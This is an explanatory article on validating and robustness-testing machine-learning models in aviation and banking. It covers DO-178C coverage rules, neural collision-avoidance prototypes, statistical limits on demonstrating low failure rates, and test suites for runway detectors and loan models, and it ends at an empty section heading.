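# Validation and Robustness Testing of Machine-Learning Systems in Aviation, Finance and Other High-Stakes Sectors

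## Why a trained model needs different checks from ordinary software

Validation and robustness testing checks, before and during use, whether a machine-learning model performs well enough for its job. A model is a function that turns inputs into a prediction, a score or a recommended action. A computer, not a person, sets the model's internal numbers, adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of data. This process is called training. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, and aircraft makers want to use them in the cockpit. Errors in these settings can kill people or lose large sums, and both industries checked their software and formulas long before machine learning arrived. In aviation, the older methods assume that a person wrote the rules the software follows.

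Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that the system and its requirements suit its real use. A system can pass verification and still fall short on validation. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. The jet carried TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system used on today's airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS II gives no such instruction below 1,000 feet above the ground, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet. The aviation news site The Air Current reported that the jet's crew got a traffic alert about 19 seconds before impact but no instruction to manoeuvre, and that US accident investigators found the equipment had worked as its standard prescribes. The investigators attributed the altitude limit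 to the transponders of the 1970s and 80s, which could not distinguish an aircraft in the air from one waiting on the runway. They have asked for a study of whether to lower the limit.

"Validation" has other uses. Banks use it to mean the whole independent review of a model. Machine-learning engineers use "validation set" to mean the data they hold back for choosing between versions of a model.

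Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps performing acceptably when its inputs or conditions change, for instance when a sensor becomes noisy. The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which a system should work. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use, and it can occur even within the design domain. For example, a lender may build a car-loan model using data on borrowers from prosperous years, then use it in a recession. The applicants still want car loans, but the link between their income and their chance of repaying has changed.

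### How DO-178C works

The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European equivalent is ED-12C. A safety assessment assigns each piece of software an assurance level from A to E, based on the harm a failure could do. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

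| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | Every statement |
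| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No set amount |

Collision avoidance ranks high on this scale. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), classes a missing or incorrect instruction to the pilot as hazardous. Software that could cause one without warning the crew must therefore meet Level B. Because pilots also look out of the window and controllers also watch the traffic, the FAA tolerates a higher failure probability than usual at that level. It does not let applicants use these safeguards to classify the failure as minor, though Maggard notes that some have tried.

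Within a level, the developer writes requirements, breaks them into finer ones, writes code for each, and keeps a record linking every requirement to its code and tests. One example of such a requirement is the rule in TCAS II for reversing an instruction. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS II was telling them to climb, and the other had followed a TCAS II instruction to descend. The version then in service could not reverse its instructions when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. Version 7.1 added logic to detect that case. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, the new reversal can occur only if at least 4 seconds remain before the aircraft are closest and at least 10 seconds have passed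 since the first instruction. These limits allow time for the first instruction to work and for the pilot to respond to a reversal.

Suppose a programmer codes those limits as a single decision with two conditions. One test with 20 seconds remaining and 12 seconds elapsed is enough for Level C, because it runs the statement that issues the reversal. Level B also requires a test in which the decision is false. Level A requires three tests: one where both conditions hold, one where only the time remaining is too short, and one where only the time elapsed is too short. Together they show that failing either condition alone blocks the reversal.

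Engineers call this measure structural coverage. The tests are based on the requirements, so if they never run a line of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code is not required. Coverage cannot reveal a rule that no one thought of, and the earlier version of TCAS II went into service with the gap in its reversal logic. But once investigators understood the gap, engineers could write the missing rule, put it in a known place in the code and test it there.

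### A neural network for collision avoidance

The planned successor to TCAS II, called ACAS X, already moves away from hand-written rules. EUROCONTROL describes its logic as a numeric lookup table. Engineers write down a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, together with costs for collisions, needless alerts and disruptive manoeuvres. A method called dynamic programming then works out the best action for each situation in advance. In outline, it gives every action *a* in every state *s* a score

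*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *R* is the immediate reward (costs count as negative), *P* is the probability of moving to the next state *s*′, the sum runs over those next states, and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the current state and issues the advisory with the highest one. The Air Current calls these tables "developed with machine learning", which is loose. The computation solves a model that people specified, and ACAS X contains no neural network.

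ACAS X is not yet in airline service. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, took effect in February 2020, and Europe has allowed the use of ACAS Xa since March 2025. But AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that no one had deployed it, and a product manager at the equipment maker ACSS expected it to enter service in the 2030s at the earliest.

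The neural network comes from research on reducing the size of the tables. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, adds left and right turns to the usual climbs and descents. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a German Aerospace Center study, puts the raw output of the dynamic programming at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after a roughly 180-fold reduction, the table for turns alone exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A small network that reproduces the table's choices would fit easily.

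Christensen and colleagues work with HCAS, an open-source design that Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer published in 2019. It is a proof of concept that imitates an early prototype of ACAS Xu and is not part of the certified standards. Each network takes three inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, and its heading relative to one's own. It returns a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). The scores also depend on the time until the aircraft are closest and on the previous advisory, so the designers trained a separate network for each combination of eight times and five previous advisories, 40 in total.

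The prototype's operational design domain is a set of ranges: distances up to 56,000 feet (about 9 nautical miles), any bearing or relative heading, and up to 60 seconds until closest approach. Both aircraft fly at exactly 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), whereas the real standards cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots, so most airline traffic falls outside the domain.

### What goes wrong with the old checks

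A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. In the HCAS version that Christensen and colleagues settled on, each network has three layers of 100 units and about 21,000 adjustable numbers, all of which are set together during training.

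*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes from an industry perspective several ways in which trained models do not fit DO-178C. The desired behaviour comes from the data, so there is no chain of increasingly detailed requirements leading down to the code. Requirements cannot be traced to code either, since no single weight carries out "turn left if the intruder is close on the right". Coverage is also uninformative, because every input exercises all the model's units to some degree and one test case can therefore give 100% coverage.

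In HCAS, 100% coverage is weak evidence that the networks are correct. The program that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a single encounter executes every statement. If the programmer codes the replacement of negative results as a decision, one encounter will very probably take both branches somewhere among the 300 units. Yet the networks do make mistakes. The table has 53,792 grid points for each of the 40 networks, or about 2.15 million in total. Christensen and colleagues found that their best networks agreed with the table at 99.65% of points on average, which leaves roughly 7,500 states where the network would give a different advisory. One test would satisfy the coverage rule and almost certainly miss all of these states. Some of the differences may be harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one, but others could turn the aircraft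 toward the intruder.

Repairs are harder too. When engineers found the fault in TCAS II's reversal logic, they could add a rule. An engineer who finds a wrong advisory in a network has no faulty line to correct. Retraining may fix that state, but it shifts thousands of weights that also determine the answers everywhere else, so the earlier test results no longer apply. (Christensen and colleagues get round this by storing the correct advisory for every grid point the network gets wrong.)

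A trained model needs different checks because it has no written account of its behaviour that a tester could go through clause by clause. The difficulty is not randomness, since a network whose weights stay fixed after training always gives the same output for the same input, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The aerospace industry recognised the problem early. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed existing aerospace standards against the way engineers develop learned systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own.

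HCAS is unusually easy to check, because its lookup table gives the right answer at every grid point and a computer can test them all. The researchers train and test the network on the same data, which would be a serious error in most machine learning but is acceptable here because their aim is to compress a known table. Even so, real aircraft fly between the grid points, where agreement at the neighbouring points does not prove that the network's output is correct. The grid also grows quickly as the domain becomes more realistic. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion states for each part of a full ACAS Xu table. A network that finds a runway in a camera image is even harder to check, since nobody can list all possible images with their correct answers.

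### A model of loan default

A model that predicts whether a borrower will default belongs to this harder class. In its simplest form it takes facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debt and recent missed payments, and estimates the probability that the borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within a year. A common choice is logistic regression:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

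Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, and each *b* is a weight that the computer fits to past loans. For an applicant with *z* = −3, the formula gives a 4.7% chance of default. If a missed payment adds 0.9 to *z*, the estimate rises to 10.9%. The bank then declines applicants whose estimate is above some cut-off, or charges them more.

An analyst can read these weights more easily than a neural network's, and would notice if the one for missed payments came out negative. Many lenders now use larger models, such as collections of hundreds of decision trees, which lose most of that readability. In either case the weights come from data on past borrowers rather than from a requirement, and in the simple version a single test runs the whole formula. The bank also has no table of right answers to test against. It learns whether a prediction was good only when the year is over, and only for the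 people it lent to, because it never finds out how the applicants it turned away would have done.

Aviation and banking call for different kinds of evidence. An aircraft maker must satisfy the aviation authority before a system carries passengers, and it cannot learn much from accidents because there are hardly any. The Washington collision was the first mid-air collision involving a US airliner since the TCAS requirement took effect in 1993. Almost all the evidence about a new collision-avoidance system therefore has to come from analysis and simulation, and the maker must assemble evidence again if it changes the system after approval. A bank with 100,000 loans and a 3% default rate sees about 3,000 defaults a year. It can compare them with its predictions and adjust the model while it is in use, and US supervisors assume in their guidance on model risk that banks will keep checking in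 this way. A single wrong prediction costs the bank one loan. The larger danger is that thousands of predictions go wrong together, as they can in a recession, and the bank can learn little about that from defaults in a calm year.

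## Estimating a failure rate from test results

The most common way to check a trained model is to keep back part of the data during training, then count the model's errors on this held-out test set. Suppose a network has to find the runway in camera images, and its developer holds back 3,000 images on which people have marked the runway. If the network finds the runway in all 3,000, its failure rate is probably low but not necessarily zero. A test with no errors gives the developer an upper limit on the failure rate, and this limit applies only to images of the same kind, in the same mix, as those in the test.

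### How many tests support a given claim

Let *p* be the probability that the network fails on a random image. If the images are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so the developer can rule out any *p* that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

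*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a network processes 3,000 test images without a failure, the developer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. This means that a network with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a network that passes is good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on how many bad networks developers submit.

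If the network fails on *k* of the images, the developer looks for the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* tests fail. Banks use the same binomial calculation when they count the days on which a trading loss exceeded a model's forecast.

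| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Tests needed to claim less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 17,000 |

### The billion-hour problem

Aviation engineers usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If each hour counts as one trial, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure to satisfy the formula. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to fly that many hours.

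Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA about conventional software. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of software that met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

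Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate the trend. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a wider range of evidence. In their analysis, a maker with both a good record on similar products and a long test without failures has only slightly more reason for confidence than a maker with one of these. Even a team that achieved such reliability would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

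In a passage reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, RTCA, which publishes DO-178C, gave no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". DO-178C relies on assurance levels instead. Littlewood and Strigini had criticised this approach in the standard's predecessors because regulators required a very low failure rate, then approved software by means that could not demonstrate it.

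The problem is milder for road vehicles, because human drivers set a less demanding standard. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no worse than that. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would have to cover the same total distance.

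Showing an improvement takes much more driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence. Testing for more frequent events takes far fewer miles. Driving 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock thought crash rates were the only measure that it might be possible to compare this way, and that even this could take years.

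### Attempts to get by with less testing

A car maker usually has some evidence of safety before its cars reach the road. For example, the car may have a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can check by conventional means. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) redoes the 275-million-mile calculation for a maker with such evidence.

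Suppose this evidence makes the maker 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. For the remaining 10%, Zhao and colleagues assume the least favourable case, a car only slightly worse than a human driver, because that is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, an increase by a factor of about 2.1. A good car will almost certainly drive *n* miles without a death, while a bad one will do so with a probability of about e^(−*pn*), where *p* is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Driving *n* miles without a death therefore multiplies the odds by roughly e^(*pn*), which reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles.

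A maker that is only 10% sure starts at odds of 1 to 9 and has to raise them by a factor of 171. That takes 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock asked for. Most of the saving in miles therefore comes from starting at 90% confidence, which the maker has to justify with other evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, one of Zhao's co-authors acknowledged that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this method.

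The same approach can carry evidence over to a new version of the car, but the new version must still drive some miles of its own. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the maker is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. If the maker is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

Redundancy is another way to reduce testing. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure per 100 million hours. Testing the whole system could not have established a rate that low.

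This argument depends on the assumption that versions of a program fail independently, which did not hold when researchers tested it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers cannot justify the assumption with more testing, because measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. There is even less reason to expect independence from neural networks trained on the same data, since a gap in the data affects all of them.

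Engineers can also split the system into parts, such as a network and a simpler monitor that catches its mistakes. If the network fails once in 1,000 runs and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those failures, the system fails once in a million runs. This calculation doesn't assume that the parts fail independently, provided that testers measure the monitor on cases where the network has failed. But to support the monitor's figure, they need 3,000 such cases, and the monitor must catch them all. At one failure per 1,000 runs, collecting these cases takes 3 million runs, the same number needed to test the whole system directly. Splitting saves effort only if engineers have an easier way to get evidence about one part, such as a proof about the monitor or a simulator search for the network's failures.

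It may also be possible to set a lower reliability requirement for the software. Bishop (2013), in *Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?*, argued that makers can claim a higher level of safety if they count protection outside the software. The FAA does this for collision avoidance when it allows for the actions of pilots and controllers. According to Littlewood and Strigini, under UK nuclear industry guidelines, designers could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support that claim, and the rest of the plant has to provide any further safety required.

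### When the bound does not hold

All these figures depend on conditions that real tests often don't meet. For example, the trials may not be independent. If the 3,000 runway images are video frames from 10 landings, frames from the same landing share the same weather, light and runway. In the worst case, the developer has only 10 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 26%.

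*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that an assessor's doubt about whether trials are independent sometimes makes almost no difference and sometimes makes the usual claim dangerously optimistic. In some cases, a test with no failures even gives less confidence than a test with a few, because strongly correlated tests would also produce a long run of successes.

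Loans have the same problem, because borrowers default together in a recession. If defaults were independent, a rate estimated from *x* of them would be accurate to within about 1.96/√*x* of its value, or about 4% for a bank that sees 3,000 defaults. A recession can push the next year's rate far outside that range.

Distribution shift can also make the bound invalid. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 images show fog. The overall limit of 1 in 1,000 holds for airports where 1% of approaches are foggy. For fog alone, the developer has only 30 trials without a failure, which support an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate. An airline that flies mainly to foggy airports needs a test with many more foggy images.

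Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training. If the developer shuffles video frames before dividing them, nearly identical frames from the same landing end up in both the training and test sets, and the network can score well on the test by memorizing them. Keeping all the frames from each landing, or each airport, in the same set prevents this. A lender can similarly train on earlier loans and test on later ones, after removing any information it learned only once the borrower had trouble repaying.

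A developer can also weaken the evidence from a test set by reusing it. Suppose 20 versions of a network each have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of processing 3,000 test images without a failure, so if the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. A developer who plans to choose among 20 finished versions can correct for this by requiring each to process about 6,000 images without a failure. But if the developer studies the failures and retrains the network to remove them, the images have become training data, and the developer needs new ones to support the next claim about the failure rate.

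Finally, testers have to know what counts as a failure. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) warned in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that such tests were now limited by how far engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that marks each answer right or wrong.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation. Many logs also record that a failure occurred without recording whether it was a false alarm or a missed hazard. Salako and Muhammad show that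 such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's failure rate on new data, calculated from its failure rate on the training data. It needs no separate test set, but it has to allow for the fact that training selected the model to fit those examples. In the simplest version, training chooses one of *M* possible models using *n* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − *α*,

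true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √((ln *M* + ln(1/*α*)) / 2*n*)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to differ from its expected value. The allowance grows with *M* because with more models to choose from, it is more likely that one fits the examples by luck.

*M* is enormous for deep networks. A network the size of those in HCAS, the collision-avoidance prototype, has 21,000 weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, there are 2^672,000 possible networks, and ln *M* is about 466,000. With 53,792 random training examples and *α* = 0.05, the allowance is 2.08. The formula then puts the failure rate at no more than 208%, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100%. Cutting the allowance to 5 percentage points would take about 93 million examples.

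The result is this loose because the formula has to hold for every setting of the weights, including settings that only memorise the examples, while training usually finds settings that do much better on new data. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, for instance by taking into account how well a network compresses. A held-out test still usually gives a tighter bound and is simpler to explain to a regulator.

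In a 2024 concept paper on machine-learning systems that assist or work alongside people, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to show that both their training and test data are complete and representative. It also asks them to manage the trade-off between bias (error because the model is too simple for the task) and variance (sensitivity to the particular examples in the training data). EASA called these a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It also managed a research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways for applicants to meet them. EASA lists guaranteeing generalisation as one of the project's three main topics.

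### A proposed statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate, based on statistical tests, that regulators could require before a system goes into use. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer must then show that the system stays within the limit. Levy and Perl want the authority to set the limit publicly because choosing an acceptable level of risk is a political decision, not a technical one.

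The measurement uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA starts with one input that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA uses the normal curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs in a category, such as images of pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Neither method needs access to the network's weights, so an outside body could repeat the test.

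Earlier work compared RoMA with exact counting on small collision-avoidance networks of 300 units. RoMA came within 1% of the exact probabilities in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours and did not finish within a day on slightly larger networks. In a test on text with random typing errors, the scores did not follow a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee did not apply, but the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values.

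That accuracy is useful for failure rates of a few percent, but Levy and Perl apply the method to a limit of one in a billion. An error of one percentage point is 10 million times that limit. On a normal curve, one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand scores are too few to check whether the curve fits that far out.

The Hoeffding margin also makes very low failure limits impractical to verify. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate the required number of images in advance. For a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the margin alone requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the network makes no errors. A computer testing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. The zero-failure formula would require 4.6 billion independent trials, 500 million times fewer.

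Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency braking system, dividing the permitted risk among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. They give no measured failure rate or sample size and call the example a proof of concept. The limit in the example is per operating hour, but the method produces a probability per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour, so the limit per image would have to be much stricter.

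The certificate would also leave out some important failures. RoMA starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it does not count pedestrians the network misses in undisturbed images, and the developer has to measure those errors separately. Random sampling can also miss a small group of disturbances that reliably cause a failure. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range. They would require a new test whenever the developer materially changes the system or it moves to a different setting.

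## Repeating tests under noise, changed conditions and deliberate manipulation

Since a held-out test supports claims only about conditions like those in its data, testers also use a robustness test suite, which repeats the test under a list of other conditions and records how much the model's performance changes. For the runway network, a tester would work through these steps:

1. Fix the version of the network, the test images and the random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices), so that someone else can repeat the run exactly.
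2. Take a change from a written list, such as fog, and apply it to every image at several strengths.
3. Record the failure rate at each strength, next to the rate on the unchanged images.
4. Compare each result with a limit chosen before the run.
5. Run the whole suite again after any change to the network, its training data or the camera.

Because the images stay the same, a higher failure rate comes from the fog and not from a harder set of airports. The tester has to set the limit before seeing the result, because someone who already knows the result can usually think of a limit that it meets.

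*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a test suite built from 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that the network did not see in training. The researchers altered each image with brightness changes, defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths, to produce 33,180 altered images. They made the suite to test monitors that should recognise bad images, but it could also test the network itself. Because the images show only 79 runways, they are far from 33,180 independent trials.

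A network can also fail at a strength between two that were tested, or only when two changes occur together. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) therefore varies the camera's roll angle and the image contrast over continuous ranges, both separately and together. Covering every combination soon requires many tests, since five changes, each either absent or at one of three strengths, give 1,024 combinations.

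Testers need to report results for each condition separately, because an average can hide a total failure in one of them. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three detectors that search for people in aerial rescue images. The detectors lost at most 11% of their recall (the share of people they find) under simulated rain, but all of it in low light.

### A runway detector at night

In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), from Airbus and the French aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, tested a runway detector on real night images. They trained a standard object-detection network on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 US airports. They trained further versions with 10,000 images of 199 airports that they made in the flight simulator X-Plane 12, half by day and half by night. The test used 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight other airports. None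 of the versions was trained on real night images.

The score is average precision, out of 100. A detector scores higher when it finds more runways, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more tightly around the runways.

| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers at each training step | 64.7 | 42.0 |
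| Equal numbers, plus a penalty for representing real and simulated runways differently | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The detector trained on real images lost about three-quarters of its score at night, when lights outline the runway and its usual colours and texture disappear. Daytime tests alone would not have revealed this drop. Adding simulated images to the training data almost tripled the night score, but the versions trained on both kinds of image still scored more than 20 points lower at night than by day.

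The differences of a point or two between the mixed versions mean little, because the test covers only eight airports and images of one airport look much alike. The gap between 15 and 43 is too large to dismiss that way, but some of the gain may come from training on 199 airports instead of 19. Chigot and colleagues also trained versions with simulated daytime images alone, and night scores for those versions would help show whether this is so, but they don't give any.

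### Whether synthetic changes predict natural ones

Real night images are expensive to collect, so most test suites alter existing images with software. The main objection is that artificial fog may not affect a network in the way real fog does. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), using networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They scored each network on images with 15 synthetic changes at medium strength, and again on photographs taken in real bad conditions. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across networks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

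| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Night, fog, rain and snow together | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic changes are a reliable substitute for real ones for comparing networks. The overall figure supports this, but the fog figure does not, and synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness change makes images lighter. A test suite can therefore include a "brightness" test without testing darkness, the condition in which the rescue detectors and the Airbus detector trained on real images failed.

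A high correlation helps an aircraft maker choose the better of two networks, but it does not show how often the chosen one will fail in real fog, which the maker also has to know.

The same doubt applies to simulators. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered the same landing approaches using three sources based on satellite images and two simulators, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. They trained eleven runway detectors on different combinations of these sources. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the other four sources, while the one trained on all five had the best average. A developer who trained and tested only in X-Plane would have missed the problem. In the Airbus study, however, a detector trained only on daytime X-Plane images scored 59.0 on real daytime photographs, slightly above the one trained on real images. Chigot and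 colleagues suggest that earlier training on ordinary photographs helped it. How well simulated images substitute for real ones therefore seems to depend on the network and its training as well as on the simulator, so a developer has to check each time with some real images.

Bougacha and colleagues also tested runway detectors just outside the operational design domain, for example with the aircraft up to twice as far off the approach path as the domain allows. A detector trained only on runways inside the domain found 4,632 of 8,178 runways in this margin. A detector also trained on examples from the margin found 7,808. All the images show good weather, so neither figure applies to fog or night.

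### Results from EASA's MLEAP project

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) applied EASA's draft objectives to three aviation uses. The objectives distinguish a model's stability under ordinary inputs from its robustness to adverse ones. Another objective covers whether training is stable, meaning that retraining on slightly different data produces a similar model.

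The first use case was a detector that looks for dents in aircraft photographs to help maintenance inspectors. On unaltered images, its average precision was about 54% for one class of dent and 69% for the other. The testers then altered 522 images at strengths from 0 to 9. Motion blur and extra brightness badly reduced performance on both classes. Under general blur, precision for the weaker class collapsed at most strengths, while precision for the stronger class fell sharply and then levelled off at around 30%. The MLEAP Consortium suspected that the weaker class had too few training examples or was harder to learn, and suggested adding altered images to the training data.

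The second use was transcribing radio calls between pilots and controllers. The target was a word error rate of 10%, or roughly one wrong word in ten. The testers sped up 3,595 recordings in steps, each cutting the length by a further 5% of the original. Two models performed fairly well until the recordings were 25% shorter, after which one deteriorated faster than the other. On recordings of German, Swiss German and Swiss French speakers, one model had error rates of 91%, 88% and 90%. These recordings came from a separate collection, and the rates are almost equal, so something other than accent may be responsible, such as the recording equipment or the phrases used.

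A developer can test the stability of training by retraining with new random seeds. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so each seed produces a different network from the same data. If five retrained networks each fail on 0.9% to 1.1% of images, the next one will probably be similar, but if their failure rates range from 0.5% to 3%, the version that passed may have done so by luck.

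The MLEAP Consortium removed training data instead. For one class of dent, the detector's performance held at around 55% even after the testers removed more than 60% of the images from its final stage of training. Performance on the other class started at only about 10% and varied erratically. That stage of training took minutes, but the consortium estimated that a single training run for the larger speech model would take 2,000 days on its server, so it could not carry out the test on that model. An authority checking such a result would need access to the applicant's computers or to equally powerful ones.

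The third use was a set of collision-avoidance networks. They have so few inputs that the consortium relied on proofs instead of altered inputs.

### Faulty records and weak subgroups

For a loan model, a badly completed form is the equivalent of a noisy camera image. In the earlier example, one missed payment raised an applicant's estimated chance of default from 4.7% to 10.9%. If the software reads a blank missed-payments field as zero, that applicant gets the lower figure. A tester can blank the field in 1%, 5% and 20% of the test records, or enter monthly income where the model expects annual income, and count how many lending decisions change. The remedy may be outside the model, such as a rule that rejects incomplete forms.

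Testers should also report results by subgroup, such as region, type of loan or airport, because a good average can hide a group for which the model works badly. But the worst group in a long list often looks bad by chance. Suppose a model fails on 5% of cases in every group, and a tester divides 2,000 cases into 20 groups of 100. Each group should have about five failures, yet there is a 73% chance that at least one has nine or more. Before concluding that a group has a real problem, the tester needs to test the model on new cases from that group.

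### Testing a credit model on later loans

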